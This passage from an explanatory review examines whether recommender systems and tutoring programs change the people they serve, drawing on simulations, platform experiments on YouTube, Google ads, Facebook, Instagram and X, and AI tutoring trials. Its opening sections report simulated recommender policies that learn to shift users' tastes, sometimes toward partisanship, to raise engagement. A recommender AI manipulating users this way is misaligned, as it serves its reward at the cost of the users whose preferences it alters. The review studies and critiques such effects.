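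Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever has the best click rate. It earned almost as many clicks as the tampering policy. They find this worrying because training kept settling on tampering even though a seemingly harmless alternative existed. But the crude policy isn't harmless in this simulation, because its random phase shows a partisan user about three opposing articles on average, and each of them makes her more partisan.

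By the definition above, the crude policy still doesn't exploit tampering, because its designers would have written the same rule for users whose opinions never change. The definition identifies policies that depend on influencing the user, but measuring how much the user changed requires a separate comparison. The result also depends on the generous assumptions that a user's partisanship never fades and that she never leaves, however many unwelcome articles she sees.

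### Predicting preference change before release

Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure for a platform about to release a new recommender. The platform would predict how users' preferences would change under the new system, compare that prediction with a baseline, and if necessary retrain the system to stay closer to the baseline.

They describe a user's preferences by a vector u, a list with one number for each feature an item can have, and each item by a similar vector x. Engagement is x·u, the sum of the products of matching entries. In their experiment, both vectors have length 1 and two entries, so each can be described by an angle on a circle. An item at the user's angle scores 1, an item at a right angle to it scores 0, and an item directly opposite scores −1.

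At each step the recommender shows a feed, and the user picks one item. Her chance of picking a given type is proportional to that type's share of the feed multiplied by e^(β x·u), where β measures how closely her choices follow her tastes. This *choice model* separates taste from supply. If a feed is 80 percent jazz and 20 percent rock, a user who likes both equally will pick jazz 80 percent of the time. A user who picks jazz only half the time must find rock four times as attractive.

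The platform records feeds and choices but not preferences, so the researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. Given a history, the network produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model combines this distribution with the next feed to predict the user's next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones.

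To test an untried policy, the researchers use it to generate a feed, sample the user's choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history, and repeat. Many such runs give a forecast of the user's preferences under that policy. Other versions of the network estimate her initial preferences from her later choices and predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the start.

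The main baseline is the random recommender described earlier, and the user's initial preferences serve as a second, cruder one. The penalty for each is the gap between the engagement of the items she picks, judged by her current preferences, and their engagement judged by the baseline preferences. If each penalty has a weight of one third, the terms combine so that the system maximizes an equal mix of three scores:

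x·u(now) + x·u(initial) + x·u(random feed)

A system that changes the user until she likes what it shows will do well on the first term and badly on the other two.

### Three scores for the same recommender

The simulated users start with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers deliberately made them exploitable by varying β, which controls how strongly taste determines choice, from 1 near 80 degrees to 4 near 270 degrees. At 80 degrees, a user is therefore 2.7 times as likely to pick an item that matches her taste as an equally common item at a right angle to it, but at 270 degrees she is 55 times as likely. Predictable users pick better-matched items, so they produce more engagement. Users also expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and their tastes drift toward those they expect future feeds to satisfy. A recommender can use this drift to move users'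 tastes around the circle.

The table shows the scores of four recommenders that could train directly on the simulated users, so errors in the network's forecasts do not affect the scores. Unlike myopic systems, "long-horizon" systems count future reward.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
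| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty has the best realized match of the four (top row), but it is the worst by both of the other measures. It drove users toward 270 degrees, while a random feed let most of them drift toward 80. An item at 270 degrees scores 1 for a user who has moved there, −0.77 for someone still at 130, and −0.98 for someone at 80. So the system showed people items that suited them very well, but that they would have disliked if it had not changed them.

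The myopic system without a penalty also moved users toward 270 degrees, though less strongly than the long-horizon system did. The gap between its score by current preferences and its score by random-feed preferences was 3.70, compared with 8.58 for the long-horizon system. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon system cut its gap to 0.71.

### What the scores leave open

The total in the bottom row isn't independent evidence that the penalty helps users. The penalized systems were trained on the same three scores that make up the total, so a higher total shows mainly that the training worked. Showing that users were better off would require an outside criterion, such as their own later judgment.

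The penalty also reduces engagement more than Carroll and colleagues suggest. They describe the loss as slight, but engagement falls by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalized long-horizon system scores higher by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), because it kept serving their old tastes after those had changed. This would poorly serve someone whose taste changed for her own reasons.

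A real platform would have to rely on the network's forecasts, which were less accurate than the rankings suggest. For the long-horizon system without a penalty, the network estimated a score of 2.05 by random-feed preferences, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized system higher overall, 14.87 to 8.91. Forecasts like these might help a platform choose between two recommenders, but they could badly mislead a platform trying to determine whether a single recommender was safe.

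The training data made the forecasts easier than they would be in practice. Half of the histories came from a recommender that showed a uniform mix of items 80 percent of the time, so the network was trained on many feeds close to the random baseline. A platform that has never run anything like a random feed would have to extrapolate much further.

The choice model is another strong assumption. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a moderately wrong choice model, its estimates stayed close to the best achievable, but larger errors in the model made the estimates worse. They point out that a wrong model tends to predict choices poorly, which a platform could notice. This check can miss a wrong model, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. The simulated users must also pick something from every feed, whereas a real user who dislikes everything in the feed can close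 the app.

### Whether a random feed can stand in for no feed

A random feed removes the recommender's control over what people see, but it still shows them many things they would never have looked for. Without a recommender, people would search, ask friends, or return to what they already know.

In the earlier example of the listener who starts at 0.3, a service that always played 0.3 would show about 0.2 of drift when measured against the random baseline, even though her taste never changed. Carroll and colleagues' second baseline, the initial preferences, partly corrects for this.

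*Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) uses a different baseline, an "organic" model in which people choose from the whole catalog according to their own tastes, with only a rough idea of what each item is like. This is closer to life without a recommender, but the measured effect then depends on how well the researchers assume people know the catalog. The simulated users can also ignore the recommendations and choose for themselves, which Carroll and colleagues' users cannot do. How much a recommender appears to change people depends partly on how much of this resistance the researchers build in.

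### Other rules for how tastes move

Curmei and colleagues criticized an earlier version of Carroll and colleagues' work for taking its rule for how preferences change from an economic theory without discussing whether the theory applies to recommendations. Simulations with other rules lead to different conclusions about the same recommender.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume *biased assimilation*, in which people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. With p for the user's taste and q for the item, both of length 1, the rule is:

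p(next) = p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length 1

The parameter η sets how fast preferences change. Suppose η is 0.2 and a service keeps playing the same item to two users. One starts 80 degrees away from the item, with a liking for it of 0.17, and the other starts 100 degrees away, with a liking of −0.17. After ten plays their likings are 0.74 and −0.74, and after twenty they are 0.99 and −0.99, so two users who started 20 degrees apart end up nearly opposite each other.

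Under this rule, maximizing ratings is almost trivial. A recommender only needs to find one item that the user mildly likes and repeat it until the user loves it. Dean and Morgenstern proved that the total rating this strategy loses, compared with a perfect match at every step, stays below a fixed limit however long the service runs. High ratings are therefore very weak evidence that a service has learned its users' tastes. If every user gets the nearest available item, people with similar but distinct tastes converge on the same item, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

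The paper therefore considers another goal, keeping the user's taste close to where it started. Repeatedly playing the item closest to her taste fails because it slowly pulls her taste toward that item. Playing a random mixture of items chosen for her can work. If two items lie 30 degrees to either side of her taste and the service plays each half the time, their pulls cancel on average. The proof requires that her sensitivity to new items decline over time and that the catalog contain suitable items around her taste. The service also has to infer her initial taste from her reactions, although each recommendation it makes to learn about her changes her taste a little.

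Biased assimilation creates another problem for the random baseline. Dean and Morgenstern cite a proof by Hązła and colleagues that a population following this rule eventually splits into two opposed camps if everyone sees the same randomly chosen items. A platform that used such a feed to measure natural drift would count the split as natural, so a penalty based on that measurement would do little to discourage a recommender from polarizing its users.

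Under pure hedonic adaptation, recommendations do not affect tastes, so the penalty for departing from the random baseline is always zero. The penalty for departing from a user's initial preferences can still be positive, so the system would give up engagement to serve tastes she no longer has, even though this would not stop her tastes from changing.

Curmei and colleagues also model operant conditioning, in which people react to surprise. A user's taste moves toward an item that turns out better than her recent average and away from one that turns out worse. If the recommender always recommends the item it predicts she will like most, her enthusiasm first builds. Her expectations rise with it, until an ordinary experience disappoints her and her interest collapses. Later another item surprises her and the cycle starts again. A measurement of drift would then depend heavily on when in the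 cycle the researchers took it.

Adding diversity to a recommender's goals does not necessarily limit such effects. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's taste last moved, so it keeps her taste moving. On simulated users whose tastes follow exposure, it achieved both higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard method that provably makes the best trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed. Consumption was more varied because the recommender kept changing what users liked.

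Data from a working platform could help decide between these rules. Curmei and colleagues calculate that under mere exposure, a user's ratings should stay fairly steady even as the content changes, provided the recommender mixes favorites with some exploration. Under operant conditioning, they calculate that ratings should rise and fall in cycles. They found no reports of such cycles in the psychological literature and did not test either prediction on a real service.

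## Experiments on real feeds, videos and advertisements

Unlike simulations, experiments on people measure what recommenders do in practice. The main outcomes are what users see, what they do, and what they come to prefer or believe. A change in one need not produce a change in the next. A new ranking rule can fill a user's feed with political posts that she scrolls past, and she can watch more political videos without changing her political views. Platforms log what people see and do, but researchers usually have to ask people what they believe.

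### What YouTube's recommender adds to users' own choices

A YouTube user who watches many far-right videos may have found them through recommendations or sought them out. To separate these two explanations, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots to make several copies of the same user. The bots are automated YouTube accounts that replay the viewing histories of real people from a panel of 87,988 Americans.

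Each history contained 120 videos. Four bots watched the first 60 in the same order, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the 60 videos that the real user had watched next, while the other three followed recommendations. One of these three always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked a sidebar video at random, and the third picked a homepage video at random. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel. They attributed the difference in leaning between the user's own path and a recommended path to the user's preference.

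The experiment used 125 histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. For centrists, the paths differed little. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the real user's. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened this gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points. The scale has a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 more such videos would widen the gap by about one standard deviation.

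Another experiment measured how quickly recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist user's videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of how long the far-right history was. On the homepage, a few far-right videos still appeared after 90 centrist videos, and a longer far-right history slowed the adjustment.

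Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating influence. This is good evidence about what YouTube recommended in early 2023, but it does not cover the period before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

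The experiment provides much less evidence about where the preferences came from. A bot has no preferences that a video could change, and the real users may have followed YouTube's recommendations for years before the panel recorded them. Suppose a viewer would have chosen videos averaging 0.10 on the partisanship scale if she had never used YouTube, but years of recommendations moved her to 0.20. If a bot that follows today's recommendations averages 0.05, the method attributes the whole 0.15 gap to her preference, even though 0.10 of it is induced drift.

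### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Google has measured a change in its users more directly, by testing whether people who see many poor advertisements in search results learn to ignore them, a habit its researchers call ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why an ordinary experiment has trouble detecting this habit.

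In an A/B test, one group of users gets the existing system (A) and another gets a changed system (B). If the test runs for months, the difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of showing different ads with any gradual change in the users. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system, which can hide the gradual change. The team found it practically impossible to remove these variations by statistical modeling.

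Suppose under A, a user sees 100 ads a month and clicks 10 percent of them. B shows her 150. At first she still clicks 10 percent, so her clicks rise from 10 to 15. After three months of B, she has learned to ignore some ads and clicks only 8 percent, or 12 ads. After a short test, Google would have expected 50 percent more clicks, but the lasting gain is 20 percent.

The team compared people with different pasts while they were seeing the same system. One way to do this is to add a *post-period*, in which everyone sees A after the treatment ends. Both groups then see the same kind and number of ads, so any remaining difference comes from what they saw earlier. However, the result is available only after the treatment, which can last several months. Users may also begin to lose the habit once they are back on A, so a late measurement would understate it.

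The other comparison shows the change while it is happening. Every day, Google gives B to a fresh random sample of people who normally get A, and compares them with people who have had B all along. The team calls this the cookie cookie-day comparison, because Google tells users apart by cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser. Here is what each comparison would find in the example after three months:

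| Comparison | Clicks by users with three months of B | Clicks by users accustomed to A | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | 12 of 150 ads | 10 of 100 ads | More ads and the learned habit together |
| Post-period, everyone on A | 8 of 100 ads | 10 of 100 ads | The habit that remains once B has ended |
| Cookie cookie-day, everyone on B | 12 of 150 ads | 15 of 150 ads | The habit while B continues |

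In both of the team's comparisons, the long-exposed users click on a fifth fewer of the ads they see. Both comparisons use Google's existing system as the baseline, so neither measures how people would behave if they had never seen a search ad.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then leveled off, roughly as the listener's taste did in the earlier exposure example. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that seeing or clicking good ads made people more willing to click later, while poor ads made them less willing. Ad quality meant how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

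These are group averages, so a fall could in principle come from a change in which users remain in the group. The team considered whether long-lived cookies might create a false effect. They argue that there is no reason such an error would follow ad quality so reliably, and that larger changes in the ads produced larger changes in clicking. This answers the worry about cookies well, but it is a less complete answer to the possibility that people who often click ads leave when the ads are bad, since their departures would follow ad quality too.

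Google changed its products as a result. In 2011 it altered the auction that decides which ads appear, to rank ads partly by their long-term effect on users and give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that this benefited both users and the business.

A longer horizon therefore benefited users at Google, unlike in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, where users' new tastes increased engagement. The new habit of Google's users reduced clicks, so the company had a reason to stop causing it.

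### Predicted ratings that pull users' own ratings

Many shops and video services show a prediction of how much the user will like an item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the prediction changes how much people say they liked the item. In two of the three laboratory experiments, participants watched a television program and rated it immediately afterward. The third used jokes, which let each participant rate many items. Some participants saw false predictions, and their ratings moved toward those predictions, with larger errors producing larger shifts. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so it was more than an automatic response to seeing a number.

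Psychologists call this pull toward a number *anchoring*, and it makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a program three stars if she saw no prediction. The service predicts four, and she gives it 3.4. The measured error is 0.6 stars, though the prediction was a full star too high. If the service trains on her answer, it will also overestimate how much she likes such programs. Explicit ratings can therefore measure realized match too, even though they might seem a better guide to taste than clicks.

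The experiments are weaker evidence that anyone's taste changed. A participant who rates a program right after seeing a false prediction may enjoy it more, or may enjoy it equally and report a higher number. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), the same team cites research in which recommendations also influenced economic behavior, which is harder to explain as only a change in how people use a rating scale. A second rating some weeks later, with no prediction shown, would be a better test of a lasting change.

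### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured viewing and opinions in the same people. They built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total.

In three of the experiments, participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose up to four more videos, each from a set of four recommendations. Under the balanced system, two recommendations shared the political slant of the last video and two opposed it. Under the slanted system, three shared it and one opposed it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again immediately after it.

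The slanted system raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. It also changed how long some groups watched. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer under the slanted system, while in another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

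Their opinions hardly moved. The researchers scored policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment was large enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. The slanted system significantly changed policy views in only one of the three experiments. In that experiment, conservatives ended 0.03 further to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended 0.05 further.

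The fourth experiment tested the concern that recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference to their opinions.

The first three experiments are precise, but the slanted system changed less of what people watched than the design suggests. Each participant chose at most four videos, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is about a quarter to a half of one video per person. Even a persuasive video would shift the group's average opinion very little if so few people watched it in place of an opposing one. The choice of starting video, which changed one whole video and the recommendations after it, slightly influenced moderates in the slanted system.

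Liu and colleagues defend the short sessions by pointing out that many persuasion experiments find effects after much shorter exposure. The median exposure in the comparable experiments they reviewed was 101 seconds. This is a good reply to the claim that 23 minutes is too short to persuade anyone, but it doesn't address effects that build up over years, which they say their design can't rule out. The recommendations in their experiment also did not adapt to each viewer's history, whereas YouTube's can.

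### Replacing the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram

Experiments on working platforms can last longer. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users during the 2020 US election. For three months, some users kept the usual algorithmically ranked feed, and others got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

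People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Guess and colleagues still detected no effect on political polarization or other political attitudes.

In related experiments with Meta, researchers reduced the number of reshared posts, showed people less from sources that shared their politics, or removed political advertisements. These experiments also left political attitudes unchanged. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast interview with Guess, concludes that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

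However, the chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. If seeing less uncivil content made people less hostile to the other party and seeing more untrustworthy content made them more hostile, the two effects could cancel. The trial shows that the two feeds had similar effects on attitudes over three months, but not that either feed had no effect.

### Turning X's feed on and off

Meta's users were already used to a ranked feed, so the trial measured what happened when researchers took it away. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers studied 4,965 active users in the United States, 76 percent of whom had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. They randomly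 assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

This gave them two experiments. Some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the ranked feed on, and some of the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed switched it off.

| Feed before, then during the study | Share of Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Follows a conservative account |
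|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Ranked, then ranked | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Ranked, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranked feed on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Switching it on shifted an index of all the questions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). When it was switched off, the index rose by 0.02 (roughly −0.03 to 0.06, calculated from the published p-value), whereas a full reversal would have lowered it by about 0.12. A small sample can't explain the missing reversal, since three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison.

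Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other (*affective polarization*).

The table also shows that the three groups who had used the ranked feed, before or during the study, gave similar answers. Anti-Zelensky sentiment, for example, was 40 to 41 percent in all three and 33 percent among people who used only the chronological feed. A lasting effect of early exposure to the ranked feed would produce this pattern. But people had chosen their original feed themselves, and those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Only the comparisons between people with the same original feed are randomized.

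Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It contained more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer by news organizations. Some people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. The researchers examined what each person's chronological feed would contain after the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher for people who had switched the ranked feed on than for people who had never left the chronological feed. Someone who later switches the ranked feed off still follows those accounts and sees their posts.

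Changes in whom people followed probably explain part of the unequal effects. The random assignment shows that the ranked feed caused those changes, but the researchers did not randomize the following itself, so they can't show that it changed opinions. The share of people who followed any conservative account also rose by only 3.7 percentage points, or about ten people in groups of fewer than 300, while the opinions in the table shifted by about 5 to 7 points. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, or the posts may have persuaded people who followed nobody new.

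People who choose a chronological feed may also differ in how they react to a ranked one. The unequal effects remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still contribute.

The ranked feed also raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched it on. The trial did not test whether the change in opinion itself increased engagement, so it does not show that X's algorithm moved people to the right as a means of increasing engagement. The shift may be a side effect of showing posts that get many likes and replies.

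### Feeds that researchers redesigned

The trials on Meta's platforms and X compared feeds that the companies could already run. Researchers can also reorder a feed themselves with a browser extension, which lets them change one kind of content and leave most of the feed unchanged.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down. Showing people less of this content reduced their affective polarization, narrowing the gap between their warmth toward each party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

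*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the same election, participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down, and another added posts from reliable news organizations. Across all five, the gap in warmth narrowed by 1.5 points. The researchers compare this to reversing two and a half years of polarization, because the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States.

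On the full index of polarization, the effect was tiny, at 0.03 standard deviations. Survey participation fell steeply, to 3,739 responses in the last survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The new feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A feed can therefore make people slightly less hostile without reducing the time they spend on the platform.

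### Two readings of the null results

One reading is that feeds have little influence on political attitudes. The Meta trial changed what people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but it did not change their attitudes. The YouTube experiments ruled out all but small immediate effects. Even the feeds that Stray and colleagues designed mostly to reduce polarization reduced it only slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that recommendations have a limited radicalizing influence, if any.

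The other reading is that the trials were unlikely to detect an influence even if there was one. Three months may be too short to change opinions that took decades to form. The participants had also used these platforms for years, so ranked feeds could already have had most of their effect. And each trial changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends, and the politicians and journalists they followed, kept posting for an audience with ranked feeds.

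The argument about time somewhat weakens the evidence from the YouTube sessions, but it applies less to the longer trials. Stray and colleagues report that users generally take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. Their trial lasted six months, and they suspect it captured the effect after users had adjusted. The change in warmth was also slightly smaller than in the ten-day trial on X. The two trials changed different content, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the effect doesn't grow over time.

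Earlier exposure is the most convincing objection because the X trial directly supports it. If Gauthier and colleagues had only switched the ranked feed off, as the Meta trial did, they too would have reported no effect on opinions. But switching X's ranked feed on changed opinions about current issues without changing affective polarization, so the X results give no reason to think that earlier exposure hid an effect on affective polarization at Meta. For that outcome, a small influence remains the simpler explanation.

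The effect of leaving the network unchanged is harder to assess. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and because people who post for a living would adapt to the new ranking. They could not measure either effect. Models often hold the network fixed as well. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates the effects of a chronological feed in which users can see only the influential accounts they have already retweeted. In that model, all the effects come from spreading attention differently among existing connections.

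Changing how a feed is ranked is unlikely to quickly alter most people's party loyalty or their hostility to the other side. But a ranked feed can move opinions on current issues within weeks, at least on X in 2023. How much people change after years of ranked feeds is still unknown. Researchers could learn more by assigning feeds at random when people first join a platform, and by giving groups of friends the same feed.

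## Tutoring systems and the learner's unaided skill

A tutoring program is meant to improve what a pupil can do without it, for example in an exam or at work. But the program can raise her scores by doing part of the work for her, so researchers have to test her without it to find out what she has learned.

### Estimating a skill from right and wrong answers

A tutor can't observe skill directly. Many programs estimate it with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. The method divides a subject into small skills, such as finding a common denominator, and assumes that a pupil has either mastered each one or not. *pyBKT* (2021), which presents a software library for these models, defines four probabilities:

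- **Initial mastery:** the pupil has the skill before the first problem.
- **Learning:** a pupil without the skill acquires it while working on one problem.
- **Guess:** a pupil without the skill answers correctly anyway.
- **Slip:** a pupil with the skill answers incorrectly anyway.

Suppose a tutor puts a pupil's chance of mastery at 0.40, with a guess probability of 0.20, a slip probability of 0.10 and a learning probability of 0.15. She then answers correctly. Either she had the skill and didn't slip, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or she lacked it and guessed, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The chance that she had the skill is therefore

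0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

She may also have learned the skill from this problem, so the tutor adds 15 percent of the remaining 0.25 and gets 0.79. A second correct answer would bring the estimate to 0.95. If her first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.22.

The standard version uses the same guess, slip and learning probabilities for every pupil, as *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) points out. Some later versions let the learning speed vary by pupil.

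### Choosing tasks and hints

According to *Learning meets Assessment* (2018), tutors use the estimate to choose the next skill or set of problems once the pupil has mastered the current one. If the tutor counts 0.95 as mastery, the pupil above moves on after two correct answers. Until then she gets more problems on the same skill. The estimate can also determine how much help she gets, perhaps a full worked solution at 0.20, a short hint at 0.60 and nothing at 0.90.

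Other tutors use data to learn what kind of help to give. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses among several hints after a wrong answer. The researchers assessed 43,000 hints and other forms of help and found trade-offs between policies optimized for different goals, so the best hint depends partly on what the designers count as success.

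### Help that stops fitting

Help that suits a novice can hinder the same person later. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues named this the *expertise reversal effect* in 2003. A worked solution spares a beginner from searching through steps she doesn't understand, so she can concentrate on the method. Once she knows the method, a worked solution makes her read an explanation she doesn't need and reconcile it with her own way of solving the problem. A tutor that works well therefore makes its own help unsuitable, and has to withdraw it as she improves.

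Help can also come at the wrong time for a beginner. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven use the term *assistance dilemma* for the problem of how much information a tutor should give or withhold. More help raises performance now but can reduce learning. Suppose hints let a pupil answer 90 percent of problems correctly, but cut her chance of mastering the skill on each problem from 15 percent to 5 percent. After ten problems with hints, she has about nine correct answers and a 40 percent chance of having mastered the skill. Without hints, she would make more mistakes but have an 80 percent chance of having mastered it.

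A tutor that maximized correct answers would help too much, giving the student hints every time. Too little help can be just as bad, because a student who is completely stuck may learn nothing. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes how much help to give as a central dispute in education between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. It argues that neither side is right in general, because the best level of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows.

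### How a tutor's own records can mislead

A correct answer after a hint partly reflects the tutor's help. Suppose the pupil whose estimate stood at 0.40 answers correctly after a hint that lets 70 percent of pupils without the skill answer correctly. Using 0.70 as the guess probability, the tutor raises her estimate to 0.54. A tutor that ignored the hint would raise it to 0.79 and might move her on before she was ready.

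Records of pupils' work can also hide differences in their skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of a programming practice site, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output with different skills, one having used AI to support practice and the other to avoid it. Contests that prohibit AI can help tell them apart.

Logs also mislead because the tutor chose the tasks by estimated skill. If strong pupils get the hard problems and later do better on an exam, hard problems will seem to help even if they made no difference. Similarly, frequent pacing looks more dangerous when sicker hearts need more of it. The log contains no cases of weak pupils getting hard problems, so it provides no direct evidence of how they would have done with them.

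Designers can reduce this problem if the old policy chose some tasks at random, by giving more weight to pupils who happened to get the tasks that a new policy would choose. Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, used logged data to select policies for an educational game and then tested the best ones on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy beat both a random and an expert-designed one, improving the researchers' measure of achievement by 32 percent. That is good evidence that logs can help find a better policy, though achievement in a game isn't the same as skill outside it. The task is harder in a course, according to Gao, Yang and Chi in *Get a Head Start*, because different groups of students may need different policies and designers have to settle on one before the next semester's students arrive.

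Testing a tutor on simulated pupils avoids some of these limits, but the simulation will favor the tutor if designers build both from the same learner model. Standard knowledge tracing, for example, leaves out forgetting, although *StanBKT* (2026) includes a probability of it. In a simulator without forgetting, pupils keep every skill they master, even if the tutor never reviews it. If pupils instead had a 5 percent chance of forgetting a mastered skill at each later lesson, only 36 percent would still have it after twenty lessons without review.

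In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill proposed simulating each teaching policy with several learner models and distrusting any advantage that appears only with the model used to design the policy. In one of their cases, a new policy for a fractions tutor looked much better than the standard policy in simulations based on the model used to design it, but was no better with real pupils. Other learner models predicted little or no advantage, so the check would have given a warning. A policy can still pass this check and then fail in a classroom if all the models share the same mistake.

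### A chatbot in math class

The best-known trial of how AI help affects later unaided performance took place in a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly a thousand students attended four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems, then took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

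The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups. The control group practiced with only their textbooks and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface with a prompt to help solve the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, whose prompt contained the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. The table shows the control group's average scores and the chatbot groups' scores implied by the estimated effects.

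| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Its guardrails seem to have prevented the harm without producing extra learning. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

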